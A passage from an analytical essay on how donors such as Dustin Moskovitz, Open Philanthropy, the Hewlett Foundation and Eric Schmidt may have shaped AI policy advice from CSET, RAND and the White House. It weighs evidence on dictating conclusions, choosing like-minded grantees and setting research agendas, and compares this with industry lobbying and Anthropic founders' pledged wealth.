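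Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had followed the ethics rules, and pointed out that President Trump had also used the law on loaned staff to hire AI experts.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity. The Washington Examiner says he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to gain personally, but the transfer came too late to affect the advice of 2023. A smaller conflict also remains. Fortune reports that the nonprofit vehicle holding the stake will reinvest the returns, so the money available for good causes may still depend on how well Anthropic does.

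### Orders, recruitment and the choice of subject

A donor could influence research by telling researchers what to conclude, supporting people who already agree with him, or deciding which questions get studied. Critics often treat these as one thing, though each would leave different evidence.

| What a donor might do | Evidence that would show it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate conclusions | Instructions, drafts changed at the donor's request, or money withdrawn after an unwelcome finding | None in Cruz's letters or the Washington Examiner's account of the loan records |
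| Choose people who already agree | Grant records that mention shared views, and views that predate the money | Open Philanthropy's published reasons for backing Matheny |
| Decide which questions get studied | New research that follows a gift, and neglect of subjects without a donor | CSET's founding focus on AI and security, and RAND's new centres and programmes |

The dates suggest that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic did not dictate CSET's advice on chips. CSET was writing about AI chips by December 2019, and Saif Khan recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in January 2021, around the time of Anthropic's first funding round. CSET had therefore developed the argument before Moskovitz had a stake to protect. Khan's advice to seize the allied lead in chips also conflicted somewhat with Open Philanthropy's worry about the pursuit of superiority.

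Grantees also disagreed in public. CSET's Dewey Murdick and RAND's Jeff Alstott gave the same Senate committee different views on whether AI made biological attacks much easier. CSET has not obviously deferred to its corporate donors either. Nvidia has given it between $2,500 and $14,999, and CSET's researchers have argued for tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. This is weak evidence, however, because losing so small a gift would cost CSET almost nothing.

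Licensing is a better test of whether Anthropic's interests governed the advice. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, opposed licensing for advanced AI. Matheny supported it, and Alstott had sent congressional staff a detailed licensing proposal in April. If Anthropic was using Moskovitz's money to get the rules it wanted, RAND was a poor choice. But Moskovitz himself could still have shaped the advice, because he might have favoured strict rules out of fear of a catastrophe. Much of the criticism assumes that a rich donor must be after profit, though a sincere donor can have just as much influence and is no more accountable to voters.

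An October 2023 CSET paper fits the critics' account better. In it, Helen Toner and two colleagues compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. Moskovitz, CSET's largest donor, was an investor in Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that he asked for the comparison, and Toner's seat on OpenAI's board should have inclined her to favour OpenAI. A reader who knew about his stake would still have had reason to check the comparison against another source.

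Researchers can also adjust their work without being told to. A think tank that needs its grant renewed may avoid criticising its donor's favourite ideas, and journalists would find no emails showing the donor's influence. CSET's large general-support grants protected it from short-term demands but did not remove this pressure, because the money still ran out every few years.

There is much stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it, and most of that evidence comes from Open Philanthropy itself. When it funded CSET in 2019, it cited the outlook it shared with Matheny and wrote that CSET shared its caution about regulation. In 2023 it explained the first RAND gift partly by praising Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. The CSET grant page, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication, cites the argument of *Technology Roulette*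 in favour of the grant. A footnote on the page discloses that Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about that report.

Every foundation chooses people it trusts, and Matheny's experience would have made him a strong candidate anywhere. But a donor's choice of whom to fund can have a large effect on government even if nobody changes an opinion. If ten experts hold different views about AI and a donor gives two of them staff, offices and time to write, officials will hear from those two far more often. The Washington Examiner similarly wrote that such giving can increase the presence of wealthy donors' preferences in policy debates.

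Donors probably affect the advice most by choosing its subjects, because that determines what officials can find when they need help. Open Philanthropy paid for a centre on security and emerging technology, and by 2022 officials in Washington had detailed studies of chip factories and Chinese military contracts. It didn't pay for a centre of that size on hiring software or welfare decisions. The institutes that studied those subjects, which were also chosen by donors, had far less money.

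The Hewlett Foundation's grants steered CSET's CyberAI project towards a field without holding its researchers to a list of topics. In 2019 the foundation's *Georgetown University* set out four starting topics: an introduction to AI and cybersecurity, attack, defence, and accidents in cyber operations. Disinformation was not among them, yet CyberAI's best-known early study was about GPT-3 and propaganda. The foundation says it renewed its support in March 2022 with $3 million over three years. Its funding also complicates the story about Buchanan, who ran CyberAI and so had a donor with no known stake in Anthropic.

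Academic experiments have so far been more useful for understanding audiences than how grants affect researchers. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, tested how stories about extinction affect the public. Researchers could study donor influence more directly by comparing what RAND published on AI before and after April 2023, or by following applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down. If those applicants kept working on the same questions elsewhere, the donor's choices would matter less than critics think.

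### Eric Schmidt and the industry's own money

Schmidt's network drew some of the same concerns a year and a half before Politico's article on Open Philanthropy. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while Aidinoff worked at the White House science office. It had similar arrangements for other staff there. Schmidt was also heavily invested in AI companies. He had chaired the NSCAI, which recommended export controls on China, so he had a more direct part in writing official advice than Moskovitz, who worked through grantees.

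Yet the science office that Schmidt helped to staff later published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which emphasized protection from discrimination. Cruz saw that agenda as a threat to AI companies, though he also accused Schmidt of using his money to benefit them. As with licensing, the donor's investments are a poor guide to what the people he paid for did.

Technology companies spend much more on influence. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is over four times what RAND received from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The comparison is loose, because the lobbying covered taxes, antitrust and the companies' other concerns, while the gifts paid for research and training. But it does show that officials who ignored philanthropic think tanks would still have received advice from companies with their own interests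 at stake.

The industry has since organised around AI in particular. The political fund Leading the Future has taken money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. The connected group Build American AI started a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, according to a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Investors also have formal positions. The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs President Trump's science council, and Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts only one scientist among the council's first 13 appointees. The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence, but the council's membership is easy to check.

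### When the donors own the AI company

Think tanks and Anthropic still overlapped after Matheny left the company's trust. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, had become a trustee. CNAS and Anthropic both support limits on chip sales to China. CNAS held that view before Fontaine joined the trust, so his appointment doesn't explain it, but Matheny had resigned to avoid this kind of overlap.

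The wealth of Anthropic's founders may soon matter more to the field than Moskovitz's. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. If even a small part of the money goes to AI policy, think tanks funded by Anthropic's founders will be advising governments about Anthropic.
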